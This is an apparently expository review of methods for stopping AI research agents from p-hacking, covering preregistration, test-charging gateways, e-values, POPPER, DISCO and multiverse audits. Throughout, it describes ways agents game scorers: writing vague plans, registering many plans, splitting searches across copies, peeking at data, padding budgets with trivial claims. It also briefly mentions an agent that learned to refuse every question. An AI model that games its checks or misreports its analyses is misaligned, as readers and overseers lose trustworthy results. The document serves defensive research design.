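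Vaccaro proposes a preregistration template for this kind of study. Researchers would record the exact model version, settings, full prompts, and rules for handling refusals and malformed answers. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. Those planning to test several models or prompts would have to list them all in advance and report every result. The template allows staged plans, such as switching to harder questions if a pilot's accuracy exceeds 90%, as long as researchers write down the rule first.

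The economist John Horton and colleagues see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because expense no longer discourages people from running many experiments in search of a result they want. Her template relies on researchers to disclose their earlier attempts honestly, but a research agent's environment can record those attempts automatically.

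### Preregistering for the next model

When a study uses a language model to label its data, fixing the outcomes in advance isn't enough, because a researcher can keep rerunning the model with different prompts until the labels give the desired result. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and a few prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result.

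Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers commit to using a model that doesn't exist yet. The researcher develops the prompt and analysis on current models, then preregisters them with rules for which future models qualify. Only the result from the first qualifying model released afterwards counts.

The researchers tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by AI, and the researchers assumed none were. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs. The researchers used 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a configuration as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3% of the reviews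 as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in calories at least 53% of the time.

| Task | Successful hacks | Hacks that failed on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) |

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They preregistered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and the first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Six of the seven hacks that had worked on the model before it failed on Grok 4.20. Even if a researcher chose the most promising configuration, at least 60% of hacks failed. Real effects that the researchers planted in the food diaries survived the change of model about as well as a repeat with the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

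The failure rates are less striking when compared with a baseline. In the food-diary task, only about 24% of all valid results reached 53%, so a configuration chosen at random would have failed about 76% of the time. Success on one model therefore gave almost no indication of success on the next. Many of these "hacks" may have been luck, since someone flipping a coin for each of 100 pairs would reach 53% nearly a third of the time. Hacks did carry over in the peer-review task, where they worked on the next model 26% of the time, compared with about 12% for all valid results.

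Most of the protection seems to come from committing to a configuration, which ends the search. Four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked by at least one of the 11 configurations, so a researcher who waited for a new model without making that commitment could have searched again. Thomas and colleagues make the same point and suggest building the protocol into autonomous research systems. Instead of waiting for a new release, a developer training agents could keep one labelling model out of the agent's reach and use it only for scoring.

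### Conforming to a plan that tests nothing

An agent can pass a plan check most easily by writing a vague plan. If it plans to "test whether the programme improves participants' finances using suitable models", it can try many outcomes and specifications without deviating. *How to design a pre-specified statistical analysis approach to limit p-hacking* (2019) reviews guidance for human trials, which recommends objective rules wherever the data will influence a choice. For example, researchers who intend to use the data to select control variables should state the selection rule beforehand. An agent can go further and submit its plan as code. The scorer can run the code on made-up data and reject any plan that doesn't produce exactly one main result without further decisions.

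An agent could also register 20 plans, one for each outcome, and report the plan that worked. It would find a false effect for the useless programme 64% of the time, and its report would match its plan. Thomas and colleagues point out that registries for human researchers have some defences against this. AsPredicted, a popular registry, blocks near-duplicate submissions, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after a set period. A training environment can limit the agent to one plan per question, or count each abandoned plan as a failed one. It should apply the limit across all copies of the agent, so that 20 copies can't register one plan each.

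If the agent has seen the results before it writes the plan, following the plan perfectly proves nothing. Vaccaro's template includes a statement for researchers to attest that they haven't begun collecting data, which discourages lying but doesn't prevent it. The scorer can test for early access by changing the outcomes just before releasing them, for example by moving a planted effect from debt to health. An agent that keeps planning to test whichever outcome had the effect before the change has probably seen the old data.

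Finally, an agent can plan a study whose result is easy to predict. A plan to test whether people with jobs earn more than people without them is easy to write precisely and follow exactly, so an agent rewarded only for following its plan would get full reward for it. The plan check should therefore only remove reward, and the scorer should either assign the questions or give more reward for those whose answers were uncertain beforehand.

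### Changing course for good reasons

Rewarding strict conformity can favour an agent that follows a plan that has turned out to be wrong. Sarfati and Vilfort discuss an experiment on sleep among poor city dwellers whose main savings measure was daily net savings. Participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, which lowered net savings regardless of how much they had been saving. The researchers decided that deposits were a better measure. A scorer that penalised every deviation would give full marks for using net savings and none for switching to deposits, and an agent trained this way would learn to ignore such problems.

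Sarfati and Vilfort cite a 2023 survey of experimental economists in which 83% supported deviations from a preregistered plan if researchers disclosed them, although they disagreed about how far these should go. A reward could similarly require the agent to report the planned analysis first, then allow it to add a better one with an explanation.

But disclosure alone is easy to exploit, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any change. The Meta user who wanted to remove an inconvenient date asked the agent for such a reason. Scoring a change requires knowing whether the agent would have made it if the results had been different.

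Sarfati and Vilfort ask the researcher to describe all the results that would have led to a deviation from the plan, then correct the new estimate for the fact that readers see it only in those cases. Suppose the agent adds one unplanned outcome, and would have reported it only if its p-value was below 0.05. The estimate is 2.1 standard errors from zero, which normally gives a p-value of 0.036. If there is no effect, 5% of estimates qualify for reporting, and 3.6% are at least as extreme as this one. The corrected p-value is 0.036/0.05, or about 0.7, so the result is almost no evidence of an effect. An estimate four standard errors from zero would still have a corrected p-value of about 0.001.

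The p-value needs no correction if the agent deviated from its plan for a reason unrelated to the data, such as an oversight in the plan or a new statistical method. The same is true if the agent changed its plan because of a pilot study on different people. When a correction is needed, it depends on an honest account of when the agent would have deviated. If the agent tried 19 unplanned outcomes and describes only one, the corrected p-value will still be too small, so the scorer should take the number of outcomes from the log.

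Better plans reduce the need for deviations. An agent can write rules in advance for many contingencies, such as using deposits if withdrawals in the final week exceed a set amount. This is slow work for people, and the 31-page plan for the sleep study still left part of the analysis open. An agent can write and test many such rules in minutes.

To handle problems that nobody foresaw, the scorer can release the data in two steps. It first gives the agent the outcomes without the group labels, which show who took part in the programme. It must also withhold any variable that would reveal the groups, such as attendance at training sessions. The agent can spot impossible values, missing answers or many withdrawals and revise its plan, but it can't see whether a revision makes the programme look better. The scorer then locks the revised plan and releases the group labels.

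## Charging agents for every test they run

A locked plan limits an agent to the tests it thought of before seeing any results. Exploratory research often needs more freedom, because one result suggests the next test. A scorer can allow this by charging for each test. The agent sends each hypothesis to a gateway, a program that holds the data, runs the test, records it and makes the next finding harder to claim. The agent can still test 20 outcomes, but the one it reports has to meet a standard that accounts for the other 19.

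### When the number of tests is known

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so 20 tests lower a threshold of 0.05 to 0.0025. With this correction, the chance of at least one false alarm among the useless job-training programme's 20 outcomes is 1 − 0.9975^20, or 4.9%, compared with 64% without it. The correction also reduces statistical power. A test that detects a certain real effect 80% of the time at a threshold of 0.05 detects it only 41% of the time at 0.0025.

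The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate instead of the chance of any false alarm. It sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest with k × 0.05/20. It then accepts every finding up to the last one that meets its threshold. Suppose a different programme gives these five smallest p-values, and the other 15 are all above 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
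|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0025 | 0.0050 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.0025 | 0.0100 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0025 | 0.0125 |

Bonferroni accepts one finding and Benjamini–Hochberg accepts four. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (Xu, Fischer and Ramdas, 2026) explains that the Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds if the p-values are independent or positively related. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, has a guarantee that holds however the p-values are related. With 20 tests, it divides each threshold by about 3.6 and would accept none of these findings.

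Both procedures need the total number of tests before they can decide on any test. An agent that chooses each test after seeing the result of the last doesn't know that total in advance. Online methods decide on each test as it arrives. Xu and colleagues cite language models that generate and investigate their own hypotheses as a reason to use these methods.

### A budget for a stream of tests

A simple online method halves the significance threshold with each test, starting at 0.025. The thresholds never add up to more than 0.05, so the chance of any false alarm stays below 5% however many tests the agent runs. But the tenth threshold is about 0.00005, and few real effects would pass it.

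Alpha-investing lets discoveries replenish the budget. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *e-GAI*, trace the idea to a 2008 paper by Foster and Stine. A common later version works like this:

1. The scorer sets a target false discovery rate, say 0.05, and a smaller starting budget, say 0.025.
2. Before each test, the gateway sets a threshold no larger than the remaining budget.
3. It subtracts that threshold from the budget, whatever the result.
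4. If the p-value is at or below the threshold, the gateway records a discovery and adds a refund equal to the target minus the starting budget, here 0.025.

In the following run, the gateway always sets the threshold at a fifth of the remaining budget.

| Test | Budget before | Threshold (cost) | p-value | Discovery | Refund | Budget after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 0.0050 | 0.300 | No | 0 | 0.0200 |
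| 2 | 0.0200 | 0.0040 | 0.030 | No | 0 | 0.0160 |
| 3 | 0.0160 | 0.0032 | 0.001 | Yes | 0.025 | 0.0378 |
| 4 | 0.0378 | 0.0076 | 0.006 | Yes | 0.025 | 0.0552 |
| 5 | 0.0552 | 0.0110 | 0.400 | No | 0 | 0.0442 |

The p-value of 0.006 passes as the fourth test but would have failed as the first.

The method works because a test of a nonexistent effect at threshold 0.004 gives a false discovery 0.4% of the time. The expected number of false discoveries is therefore at most the expected sum of the thresholds. The budget can't go below zero, so that sum can't exceed the starting budget plus the refunds. This total is at most 0.05 per discovery, or 0.05 if there are no discoveries. If the agent tests the useless programme's 20 outcomes this way, its chance of any false discovery is about 2.4%.

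This argument assumes that each p-value stays valid whatever the agent has already seen. Testing one dataset repeatedly can break that assumption, because the earlier results contain information about the next one.

### Evidence that an agent can add to

Ordinary p-values also fail when the agent decides how much data to collect as it goes. If it checks the p-value after each of ten equal batches and stops as soon as one is below 0.05, it raises a false alarm about 19% of the time.

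An e-value measures evidence in a way that allows for this. It is never negative, its average is at most 1 if there is no effect, and it can be read as the result of a bet. Suppose the agent starts with $1 and looks at randomised pairs of people, one in the job-training programme and one outside it. It multiplies its money by 1.4 whenever the participant earns more and by 0.6 whenever the other person does. If the programme does nothing, the two outcomes are equally likely, and the agent can't expect to gain. If participants come out ahead in 70% of pairs, its money typically reaches $20 after about 36 pairs.

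If the programme is useless, the chance that the money *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The agent can therefore check the results after every pair, stop when it likes, or collect more data because the evidence is promising, and its false-alarm rate will still be at most 5%. It can also combine tests by multiplying their e-values, provided each e-value is valid given everything the agent knew when it chose the test. This suits an agent that can't say in advance how many steps an investigation will take.

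An agent that has only a p-value can convert it with the formula

e = κ × p^(κ − 1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1, fixed beforehand. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.0025 becomes an e-value of 10, 0.05 becomes 2.2, and 1 becomes 0.5. Any p-value above 0.25 reduces the accumulated evidence, so the formula charges the agent for running an unpromising test. The conversion is costly, however. A single test needs a p-value of 0.000625 to reach an e-value of 20.

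### Accounting that the agent can't skip

*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) describes a gateway built for agents that try to improve machine-learning models. It uses LORD, a form of alpha-investing in which recent discoveries raise the threshold most. The controlling program is written in Haskell, a language with strict rules about how data pass between functions, and none of its functions can test a hypothesis without updating the budget. The agent writes the code that builds a model, and the gateway tests the model on validation data reserved for that hypothesis, so earlier results can't influence the choice of test through shared data. With five hypotheses, however, each gets only a fifth of the validation data.

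In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, the fixed 0.05 threshold gave a false discovery rate of 41%. LORD reduced the rate to 1.1%, well below the 5% target, but detected only about 58 of the 200 real effects (29%), compared with about 128 (64%) for the fixed threshold.

The simulation drew valid p-values, but a case study shows what happens when they are invalid. The agent proposed five ways to improve a wine classifier. The gateway first used a t-test that treated overlapping parts of the data as independent. Three proposals got p-values below 0.0001 and passed LORD's strict thresholds. A valid test on separate data gave the same three proposals p-values between 0.125 and 1. In a further check with no real differences, the faulty t-test gave a significant result 37% of the time. The gateway therefore has to choose and run the test itself, since correct accounting can't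 fix an invalid p-value.

Sargsyan also notes that the system doesn't stop an agent from choosing a weak baseline, which makes any change look like an improvement.

### POPPER

An agent often has several ways to test a broad claim. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, present POPPER, which combines the results of such tests by multiplying their e-values. One agent proposes a measurable consequence of the claim, seeing only the names and descriptions of the available data. A judge model rejects consequences that aren't relevant to the claim. A second agent runs the test, and POPPER converts the p-value to an e-value, using κ = 0.5 in the published example. Testing ends when the product of the e-values reaches 1/α or the agent reaches its limit on the number of tests.

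One claim was that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune protein. The first test found no evidence for this (p = 1), leaving an e-value of 0.5. The second looked for correlated gene activity across tissues and got p = 0.0088, which raised the combined e-value to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth used rare genetic variants and got p = 0.00047, which raised the combined e-value to 30.78, above the threshold of 10 for a 10% error rate. This final figure is correct only if the third test halved the e-value, as a p-value of 1 would.

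Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 published findings from six fields (DiscoveryBench) and on claims about which genes regulate interleukin-2 and interferon-gamma. They shuffled columns of the data to create false claims. The target error rate was 10%.

| Method | False claims accepted: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma | True claims accepted: DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 | Interferon-gamma |
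|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| POPPER without the relevance judge | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 89.7% | 71.7% |
| Same agents, p-values combined by Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74.1% | 80.0% | 65.0% |
| Ordinary coding agent | 7.8% | 0% | 0% | 38.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |

Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, doesn't account for an agent that decides when to stop testing, and it accepted two to three times as many false claims as POPPER. The relevance judge matters about as much on the gene tasks, because the mathematics assumes that if the main claim is false, every consequence the agent tests is false too. An irrelevant consequence can still be true, and then it counts as evidence for a false claim.

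The guarantee also depends on competent agents. These results used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 claims under the same accounting. Misinterpreted p-values were the most common cause in an analysis of failures, at 36%. Shuffling a column also removes correlations that come from a shared cause, so these error rates don't measure how often POPPER would mistake such a correlation for regulation.

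### DISCO

POPPER gathers evidence on one claim at a time, but an agent that explores may end up with dozens. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) addresses this with DISCO. DISCO looks for patterns in the behavior of generative models, such as writing longer recipes in French than in English, and hasn't been applied to findings in scientific data.

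In each round, an agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one, and DISCO sends the model a batch of queries. DISCO converts the result into a p-value and then an e-value, and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by that e-value. A hypothesis leaves the search once its total reaches 50 or it has had three rounds. When the queries run out, DISCO applies the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg. In its basic form, with K hypotheses and a target false discovery rate α, this procedure accepts the k strongest hypotheses if each has an e-value of at least K/(αk). With 20 hypotheses and a 10% target, accepting one requires an e-value of at least 200, while accepting five requires at least 40 for each.

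K is the number of hypotheses the agent tested. Earlier methods required an upper limit set in advance, so an agent that was allowed 100 hypotheses but tested only 20 would face thresholds five times as high as those based on the 20 it tested. But if the agent could decide whether to add hypotheses after inspecting the results in detail, K would depend on the evidence, and the usual guarantee would fail. The standard version of DISCO therefore shows the agent only a rough band for each hypothesis's evidence, never the model's outputs, and adjusts the final threshold for the information the bands still reveal.

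To evaluate DISCO and existing methods, Madras and colleagues tested each claimed behavior on 100 new queries and estimated the share of false claims from the resulting p-values. Existing methods that let a language model decide what it had discovered had false discovery rates of 40% or more. Adding the e-value procedure to these methods lowered the rate to around the 10% target but also removed 36% of their true discoveries on average. DISCO stayed within the target and found more true behaviors than the other methods with the same guarantee.

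A generative model can supply fresh data for every test with a few queries. A research agent with one dataset from a finished trial can't get new participants this way, so it would have to divide the data or accept weaker guarantees.

### Setting the price of a test

These systems make false findings rarer but don't ask whether an agent would still gain by trying for one. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, study this for a regulator and a drug company that knows whether its drug works. Suppose approval is worth R, a trial costs C, and a useless drug passes with probability α. The company expects to make αR − C from a useless drug, so it profits from running the trial unless

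α ≤ C/R

With R = 100 and C = 1, a threshold of 0.05 gives the company an expected profit of 4. The company breaks even at a threshold of 0.01 and loses 0.5 at 0.005. In the paper's version, a trial costs $10 million and approval brings in $1 billion. If useless drugs outnumber effective ones 20 to 1 and every company applies, 56% of approved drugs are useless, even though each trial has a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power.

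The paper applies the rule to simplified versions of US drug approval, assuming $50 million in trial costs. If approval requires two successful trials, a useless drug has a 0.0625% chance of being approved, so testing one is profitable on average only if approval is worth more than $80 billion. If one success in two trials is enough, the chance rises to 4.94%, and testing a useless drug becomes profitable once approval is worth about $1 billion.

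A pass-or-fail threshold is only one possible contract. Bates and colleagues prove that a contract keeps every useless product from being profitable exactly when the reward divided by the cost is an e-value. A scorer could therefore have the agent stake one point on a hypothesis, then return a number of points equal to the final e-value. The agent can't expect to gain from testing a hypothesis with no real effect, but its reward for finding a real one grows with the evidence.

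*Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to agents that choose when to stop. A scorer can award points at the end, according to the final e-value, or along the way. In the second case, it can't simply reward the highest e-value so far, because even a useless product's e-value can rise by luck. One safe schedule for a one-point stake awards 0.2 points when the e-value first reaches 2, another 0.4 at 4 and another 6.4 at 8. A useless product reaches these levels with probabilities of at most 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, so its expected reward is at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.8 = 1 point.

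### What replaces money in training

An agent in training has no money, and the computing cost of another specification is too small to deter it (less than two cents in the experiment by Miao and colleagues). The developer therefore has to deduct points from the reward for each test. The C/R rule is easier to apply here than in drug regulation because the developer sets both C and R.

If an agent earns one point for each result that is significant at the 0.05 level, charging it 0.05 points per test removes the expected gain from testing nonexistent effects. A higher charge also discourages the agent from testing unlikely hypotheses. With 80% power and a charge of 0.1 points, a test is worth running only if the agent thinks the effect has at least a 6.7% chance of being real.

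The charge fails if the agent doesn't bear its losses. If the training code replaces negative totals with zero, an agent whose total has fallen to zero can keep running tests with no further penalty. A lab that keeps the best of many finished reports has the same problem, because the charges in the sessions it discards don't affect its choice.

Rescaling rewards by their spread within a group also distorts the charge for each test. Suppose four of eight attempts each stake one point on testing a real but small effect, with a 5% chance of winning 100 points, while the other four do nothing. Each stake has an expected gain of 4 points. In 81% of such groups nobody wins, and rescaling turns the one-point loss into a score one standard deviation below the average. When one attempt wins, rescaling shrinks its 99-point gain to 2.6 standard deviations above the average. On balance, training would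 discourage a test that gains points on average. Leaving out this step, as Damani and colleagues do, would be safer here.

A charge for each test would, on its own, teach an agent to avoid uncertain questions, so it works better with a reward for null results that pass an equivalence test. No published study appears to have trained a research agent with such charges. POPPER's guarantee assumes that the agents' training was independent of the data they test, which would no longer be true if developers repeatedly trained agents on the same datasets.

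### Ways around the gateway

An agent can judge results without running a formal test. It could print the average of all 20 outcomes for each group, see that debt has the largest gap relative to its spread, and send only debt to the gateway. The gateway would record one test and apply a threshold of 0.05, and the agent would again find a false effect 64% of the time. Plots and regression summaries reveal the same information. POPPER and DISCO limit this by restricting what the agent sees before it chooses a test. A scorer with one dataset can split it and make the outcomes in one part available only through the gateway.

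The agent can also split its search across sessions or copies. If 20 of them each get a new error allowance of 0.05 and test one outcome, the chance of at least one false positive is again 64%, even though each session accounts for its own tests correctly. All sessions working on the same question and dataset should therefore share one budget.

An agent can do something similar within one session by redefining the family of tests, the group that a correction covers. It could describe the 20 outcomes as four separate studies of five and use a threshold of 0.01 in each. The chance of at least one false finding would rise from 4.9% to 18%. The agent could also call the failures "exploratory" and leave them out of the count. The agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested did something close to this when they chose, after seeing the data, which tests to count. The scorer should define the family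 before the agent sees any results.

With alpha-investing, an agent can earn budget by testing claims that everyone already knows are true. In the scheme from the table, confirming ten obvious facts raises its budget from 0.025 to 0.114. If it then tests the useless programme's 20 outcomes, its chance of at least one false discovery is about 11%, compared with 2.4% without the easy tests. The false discovery rate stays within its limit because the ten true findings count towards the total number of discoveries, but that doesn't help a reader who cares only about the programme. E-value methods have the same weakness when their thresholds fall as discoveries accumulate. The remedies for trivial claims under other rewards work here too, and the scorer can also keep a separate budget for each question.

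### When the budget runs out

Charging for tests can also stop useful work. After 20 failures in a row, the alpha-investing scheme above sets the next threshold at about 0.00006. An effect that a single test at 0.05 would detect 80% of the time then has an 11% chance of passing. Statisticians call this alpha-death. An agent that begins with difficult questions, or is unlucky, may later be unable to confirm a good idea.

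The simplest remedy is to use the budget more slowly. Zhang, Wei and colleagues suggest giving the first test a share of the budget roughly inversely proportional to the expected number of tests. Their method then raises the share after failures and lowers it after discoveries. For long streams of tests, they also propose versions in which old tests gradually count for less. These versions keep an agent working for longer, but they limit a false discovery rate weighted toward recent tests, not the rate over the agent's whole history.

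New data can justify a new budget, as long as the agent can't choose the data after seeing them. With e-values, the agent can return to a promising hypothesis and build on the evidence it already has. If the e-value so far is 8, new data need only multiply it by 2.5 to reach 20.

The scorer can also let the agent keep exploring after it has used up its budget, as long as the agent labels those results as unconfirmed and gets no reward for them as findings. In training, a developer could start with a low charge and raise it as the agent becomes more competent. If the charge starts high, an untrained agent could learn to run no tests, much as the search agent learned to refuse every question.

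## Multiverse and specification-curve audits

Penalising tests limits how far an agent can search, but it doesn't show what the agent would have found in the analyses it never ran. A multiverse audit includes those analyses by running the multiverse, the set of all defensible specifications for one question and one dataset. An auditor, which can itself be an agent, lists the choices a careful analyst could make, runs every combination, sorts the estimates, and checks where the reported one falls. An agent that searched for an unusually favourable specification therefore gains little by hiding the others.

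### One trial, twelve specifications

Suppose an agent reports that a job-training programme raised earnings by $40 a month (p = 0.03). The agent measured earnings in the twelfth month, left out people aged 55 and over, and used no control variables. The auditor judges that three earnings measures, two samples and two sets of controls are defensible, which makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 specifications. The table gives the estimated gain for each specification in dollars a month. For simplicity, every estimate has a standard error of $18.

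| Earnings measure | Everyone, no controls | Everyone, controls | Under 55, no controls | Under 55, controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 22 | 18 | 40 | 31 |
| Average of months 10 to 12 | 12 | 9 | 24 | 17 |
| Average of months 1 to 12 | −3 | −5 | 8 | 4 |

The estimates, sorted by size, are −5, −3, 4, 8, 9, 12, 17, 18, 22, 24, 31 and 40. A specification curve plots them in this order and marks the choices behind each one underneath. The agent reported the largest estimate, the only significant one.

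The simplest reward is the share of specifications whose estimate has the same sign as the reported one, here 10 of 12, or 83%. This is weaker evidence than 83% suggests, because all 12 estimates use data from the same people, so a fluke in the data pushes most of them in the same direction. If the programme has no effect and every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.7, any two still have the same sign 75% of the time.

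The scorer could instead reward reports close to the median, which is $14.50:

reward = exp(−|report − median| / standard error)

The agent's reported estimate is $25.50 from the median, or 1.4 standard errors, and earns 0.24. Reporting the $17 estimate would have earned 0.87. This discourages p-hacking. If the programme had no effect and the correlation were the same, the best-looking of the 12 estimates would be significant 23% of the time, but an estimate from the middle of the curve only about 2% of the time. But the reward also favours conformity. If participants spent most of the year in training, month 12 may be the only sensible measure, and an agent that recognised this would lose points for being far from eight estimates of the wrong outcome.

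A third reward is based on a test of the whole curve, following the specification-curve analysis of Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020). The auditor shuffles the labels that show who won the lottery for places, which removes any real effect, then reruns all 12 specifications and records the median estimate. After many shuffles, the auditor counts how often the median is at least as far from zero as $14.50. With a correlation of 0.7 between estimates, this happens about 35% of the time, so the curve gives almost no evidence of an effect. The test accounts for the overlap between specifications because every shuffle preserves it. The agent gains nothing by searching among the 12 estimates, since the test result doesn't depend on which one it reports. But if the scorer gives credit only when the test is significant, a sound null result still earns zero.

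### Fixing the grid before seeing the results

Real papers involve far more choices than this. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 to audit 324 papers based on 13 natural experiments. A natural experiment is an event, such as a change in state law, that affects some firms and not others for reasons unrelated to the outcome being studied.

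For each paper, agents first tried to reproduce the main estimate. One agent then listed the choices behind it and the options for each. The median paper had 26 choices with 215 options in total. A second agent, the choice auditor, rated every option as valid, questionable or invalid. To be valid, an option had to fit the paper's claim, be statistically sound, and not duplicate another. For example, controlling for a variable that the treatment affects would usually be invalid. The auditor rejected 21% of the options. It then picked the four to eight choices it judged most important and combined their remaining options into a grid of 100 to 250 specifications. Every other choice stayed fixed at one option.

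The auditor had to finish the grid and choose how to calculate the p-values before any agent estimated an alternative specification. Otherwise, an auditor that saw one estimator make an effect disappear could p-hack the audit by finding a reason to call that estimator invalid, or to keep it and reject the others. For the same reason, the agents that rebuilt the data were not allowed to regress any outcome on the treatment, and no agent was allowed to read published criticism of the paper.

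The auditor was only partly blind, since it knew the published result, and the models had probably seen most of the papers in training. To check the auditor's judgement, another agent restored each paper's own choices wherever the auditor had excluded them. For the 251 claims affected, average support rose only from 23% to 26%, so the exclusions explain little of the low support.

### What the audits found

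Gao and Xiao measure support as the share of specifications that keep the published sign with a p-value below 0.10. Across 304 claims that reported an effect, average support was 25% and the median was 15%. For 23% of the claims, no specification met both criteria. An average of 68% of specifications kept the published sign regardless of p-value, so changing the analysis more often removed significance than reversed the effect.

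These numbers probably make the papers look worse than they are. The agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers and rebuilt most of the other datasets from databases. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates. Average support was 41% for reproduced claims and 14% for the rest. Support also depends on statistical power. If each specification has a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, expected support is 50%, even if nobody p-hacked.

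Robustness checks in papers can make findings look more robust than they are, because they usually change only one analysis choice at a time. When the agents could identify a reproduced claim's original specification, the claim held in 81% of cases under the paper's own choices, 64% with one choice changed, and 47% with three or more changed. A reward that counts one-change checks would therefore overstate robustness.

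In 16% of the claims, a single choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half the specifications under one option and in no more than 10% under another. In one paper about a state law, the claim held in 100% of specifications with one estimator, 81% with a second and 2% with a third. The most influential of several choices will always look important, so Gao and Xiao compared their results with grids in which they had shuffled the option labels. The most influential choice typically changed the share of specifications supporting a claim by 23 percentage points in the real grids and 7 in the shuffled ones, where a single choice almost never decided the result.

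As a reward, this measure would undervalue null results. The 16 papers that reported no effect had an average share of 7%, which is consistent with their conclusion but would earn them almost nothing. The scorer could reverse the score for null claims, but then an imprecise study would earn nearly full marks because few of its specifications would be significant.

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, avoided most of the reproduction problem by auditing ten papers for which a management journal had published data and code. The agents reproduced every main estimate, then ran 1,755 specifications under similar rules but with a significance threshold of 0.05. The table shows five of the ten papers, which the researchers left anonymous. A placebo test checks for an effect where there can't be one, such as on outcomes from before the treatment.

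| Paper | Specifications | Published sign | Published sign and significant | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | The whole curve passes a permutation test (p = 0.035) |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | The validation agent rated the paper's own standard errors invalid |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | Most specifications point the other way |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | The smallest p-value is 0.12 |
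| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Only one of the 91 significant specifications passes a placebo test |

Paper J has a higher share of significant specifications than Paper A, but Paper A does better on the other tests. A reward based on the share alone would wrongly rank Paper J higher.

The audits cost between $28 and $96 per paper and took a median of about three hours of agent time. A reviewing agent caught five errors serious enough to make results untrustworthy. The problems it found included an invalid shuffling procedure that another agent had labelled a randomisation test. The ten papers were not a random sample, so their survival rates don't describe the journal as a whole.

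### Curves from the agents' own searches

Miao and colleagues had agents test whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, then built a specification curve from the specifications the agents logged instead of from a fixed grid. They added a neutral persona to the ones for and against immigration, and ran 20 agents with each persona. The opposed personas were meant to explore analyses that a neutral agent might not try. Of about 6,000 logged specifications, 4,392 passed a quality filter and a review for major errors.

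The estimates ranged from negative to positive, and 71% were negative. How the agents measured immigration mattered most. Specifications that used the number of immigrants living in a country tended to give negative estimates, while those that used the number arriving tended to give positive ones.

Miao and colleagues then define an m-value, which locates a reported result t within this distribution:

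m = 2 × min(share of specifications at or below t, share at or above t)

In the 12-specification example, the $40 report has an m-value of 2 × 1/12, or 0.17. A low m-value means few defensible analyses give such an extreme result. If analysts picked specifications at random from the pool, 5% of their reports would have an m-value below 0.05.

Miao and colleagues applied this to 897 specifications that 42 human teams had reported on the same question. The m-value was below 0.05 for 13.5% of all the human specifications and 40% of the significant ones, compared with 16.7% of the agents' own significant specifications. The researchers interpret the excess as consistent with selective reporting. But about a fifth of the human specifications used types of model that the agents never tried, so some may be extreme because of their method. The choice of agent seems to matter less, since 93% of the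 human specifications stayed on the same side of the 0.05 threshold when the researchers rebuilt the pool with Codex instead of Claude Code.

The review that decides what enters the pool is less certain. The reviewing model passed 86% of the agents' final reports. In a sample of 40 reports, most of the human experts passed 78%, and the model's verdict matched theirs on 70%. If the model also passed 86% of that sample, chance alone would produce about the same agreement.

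A pool of logged specifications is also hard to summarise, because agents describe the same choice in many ways. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) present a tool that identifies the choices from the agents' code instead of a prepared list. They applied it to 204 agent analyses and 19 human-team analyses of whether football referees give more red cards to darker-skinned players. A language model extracts every decision from the code and groups them using two rules. Two decisions count as the same option if swapping them would leave the analysis unchanged. Two options are alternatives only if a competent analyst could not use both in the same script.

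ForkSCOPE found 777 options at 317 decision points. Only 17 points were both common and contested, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and then chose different options. About 60% of the most common points were missing from a fixed list other researchers had used for the same agent analyses. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code but not in the written report, so an auditor that builds its grid from reports alone would miss them.

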